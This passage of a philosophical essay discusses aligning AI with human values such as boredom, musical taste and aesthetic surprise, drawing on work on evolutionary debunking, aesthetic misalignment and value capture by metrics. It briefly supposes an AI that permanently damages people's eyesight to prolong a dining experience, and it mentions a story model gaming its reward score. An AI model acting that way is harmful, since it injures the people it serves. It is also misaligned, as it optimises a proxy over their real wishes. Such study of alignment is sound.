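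A small example shows why boredom matters. Suppose a listener values one song at 10 and another at 9. Each time a song is repeated on consecutive evenings, its value drops by 2, and an evening without it restores its full value. If she alternates the songs, she gets an average of 9.5 per evening. An AI that ignores boredom assigns the better song a value of 10 every evening, so it plays that song each time. Over six evenings she gets 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, an average of 5.

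Some readers reply that an AI would not need boredom as a separate value, because any capable agent has to explore to reach its goals. But that kind of exploration is no longer useful once the agent has found the best option, whereas a listener gets tired of even the best song.

Yudkowsky's fragility argument is less convincing for particular tastes. Losing boredom might spoil almost every other pleasure, but losing Schubert's music would mainly hurt the people who love it. The argument is therefore a good reason not to leave out a value merely because it looks useless, but it doesn't establish how much weight the value should get.

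### Whether selection discredits a value

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origins of our values to question whether we are justified in holding them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. A debunker makes a similar case about values:

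1. Natural selection significantly shaped our values.
2. Natural selection does not track the truth about what is valuable.
3. Our values are therefore unjustified.

Some versions cast doubt on all moral values, while others cast doubt on only a few, such as a desire for retribution or a preference for our own species. Without assuming that any of these arguments succeeds, Dale and Saad argue that alignment has to deal with them, because a capable AI will come across them and might change its values in response. Aiming the AI at human preferences does not avoid the problem, since people may want the AI to take good evidence about their values into account.

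Preference learning offers little help in teaching an AI how to respond to debunking arguments. Dale and Saad note that inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF would need examples of people responding well to these arguments, and experts disagree about what a good response is. Training on a few uncontroversial cases could also go wrong. An AI that learned to reject favouritism towards one's own species might also reject the special importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad suggest training the AI to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. They would also rather it changed its values too little than too much, because too little change can be corrected later, while a powerful AI that wrongly abandoned a good value could do permanent damage.

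Dale and Saad also propose a parliament of AI systems with different philosophical outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They reason that an argument that misleads one member will probably not mislead the others. How well this works depends largely on how independent the members' errors are. If each of three members has a 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, all three will accept it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. Dale and Saad's example uses three differently trained copies of GPT-4, which would share many weaknesses.

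A byproduct value might seem less vulnerable to debunking than an adapted one. Natural selection may have biased parents towards their own children, because parents with that bias left more descendants. It did not select for a pianist's love of Schubert, so debunking arguments based on reproductive advantage do not directly apply to that love.

But escaping that charge does not justify the value. The belief about baobabs is discredited because the pill's effect had nothing to do with where baobabs grow. The belief would be just as unreliable if it had been an accidental side effect of a headache pill. Byproducts may also lack a defence that some adapted values have. Some philosophers argue that survival really is good, and that natural selection led us to think so because creatures who valued survival tended to survive. In that case, selection pushed us towards a true belief, though not because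 it was true. No similar explanation connects the accidents of human hearing with the merits of a sonata.

A better defence is that byproducts of evolution can be reliable when they come from a reliable ability. Natural selection did not favour skill at proving theorems about prime numbers, but people can check such proofs. Listeners can likewise compare performances, notice more with practice and change their minds, though it is much less clear in music than in arithmetic that this brings people closer to a truth.

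Whether a value's origin should affect its weight also depends on whether the value involves a claim to truth. "I love Schubert" reports an attitude, and there is no further fact about Schubert that it could get wrong. Dale and Saad make a similar point about etiquette, which few people would try to debunk because our attitudes settle what counts as polite. "Schubert's last sonatas are great music" and "a life without music is poorer" do more than report an attitude, so a debunker can ask what would make them true. A person might still drop a plain preference after thinking about its origin. But the plain preference matters most for preference learning, and it is the least exposed of the three to debunking, whether it is an adaptation or a byproduct.

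### Keeping AI out of step with present taste

In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, Helliwell (2024) argues that we should not want AI to be fully aligned with our aesthetic values. Her conclusion supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, in which AI shares some human values but not all of them. In *The Art of Misalignment*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, she reasons that people have often rejected art that later generations loved, such as Van Gogh's paintings, and that an AI that gave us exactly what we like now would never make such works. Full alignment would therefore cut us off from new kinds of aesthetic value.

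Helliwell expects AI to depart from human taste partly because it perceives differently. Some vision systems classify pictures more by texture than by shape, while people rely more on shape. A system might infer from our liking for landscapes with trees that we like green. It might also have a different threshold for boredom and keep producing almost identical images that it registers as new. Departures like these could be worthless, but others might interest us. Helliwell mentions artists who seek out the weirdness of AI images, with their extra fingers and misplaced features. One of the podcast's hosts, who plays the piano, imagined an AI writing twenty-note chords that would sound jarring at first but might later become pleasant.

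She does not want this freedom to extend to ethics. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that people enjoy eating in dark restaurants because losing sight makes them notice other things. It then permanently damages people's eyesight to make the experience last.

The hosts suggested that our deeper values may stay the same while art changes our understanding of them. Listeners in 1913 may have valued beauty and power all along without hearing them in Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, and an AI aligned with those deeper values could have written it. Helliwell agreed that this was possible but doubted that a system could find values people don't know they have, because their behavior would not yet reflect them. Her reply is persuasive, and it turns her argument into a point about evidence. A reward model trained on the votes of the 1913 audience would have scored the piece badly,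 however accurately it predicted those votes.

Being out of step with taste is poor evidence of merit, because people remember Van Gogh and forget the many rejected painters whom nobody ever came to admire. Helliwell's argument can still hold if unconventional pictures take little effort to produce and people are free to ignore them. If one strange picture in twenty thousand eventually wins admirers, a generator that made a million pictures, one in twenty of them strange, would produce two or three that do. Its users would still get conventional pictures 95% of the time.

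Many people also want art to surprise them. An AI that satisfied that wish would sometimes go against their present taste but still be aligned with what they want overall. The argument is therefore stronger against copying people's current choices than against alignment itself. It applies to tastes of any origin, including those that natural selection favoured, because people can learn to enjoy unfamiliar food as well as unfamiliar music.

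### When a score replaces a value

Human taste could also shift towards whatever a system measures. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps were more important than art or friendship. In Nguyen's account, the step count was clearer than anything competing with it, and no similar device measured art or friendship.

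Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when a person or group has rich or still unformed values, their surroundings present a simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. By contrast, someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier, and then changes the target is using the number as a guide and still bases her decisions on her own values.

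Nguyen also describes a less obvious form, in which people describe their values as before but use the metric to apply them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citations. A developer could say that he wants beautiful pictures, but choose which model to release by its reward score.

Guo and colleagues call a single aesthetic reward score a classic case of value capture. The model in training strictly fits the definition only if it already had richer values for the score to displace. The definition fits developers and users better. Developers can come to treat a high score as the goal, and users can come to prefer the kind of picture they are always shown, which Guo and colleagues call "reversed alignment". The researchers who noticed that their story model kept writing "galactic", and revised the reward to stop it, were using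 the score as a guide rather than as the goal.

People can choose value capture. Many buy a Fitbit for the motivation, and it does get them to walk more. Nguyen still objects because institutions need measures that are stable, easy to collect and the same for everyone, and such measures leave out whatever is subtle or personal. He accepts that the benefits sometimes outweigh this loss. Ian Leslie, in his newsletter The Ruffian, finds Nguyen slightly vague about what values are, but takes him to mean the things we care about most, which we discover through trial and error. On that reading, capture does most harm to people who are still finding out what they like. For example, a music student who practises only what an app rewards may never learn whether she would have loved Bartók.

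In this account, the values most at risk are those that are hard to measure, whether or not they have an evolutionary function. Friendship is about as likely to have a function as any human value, but the step count displaced it along with opera. Similarly, law school rankings led many prospective students to stop asking what they wanted from a legal education, which has obvious practical uses, and to aim for the highest-ranked school instead.

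One response is to give AI systems a richer description of what people value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that utility functions, preference orderings and unstructured text all make it hard to distinguish values from other signals. It proposes "thick models of value", which represent values and norms with more structure. Such a model might record that the pianist loves the moment when a difficult phrase comes right, as well as that she chooses the piano over bed three evenings in four. But somebody has to design the structure, and a company with millions of users will want to use the same one for all of them. Nguyen worries about this pressure towards uniformity. Even a detailed description could displace the pianist's own values unless she can revise it as they change.
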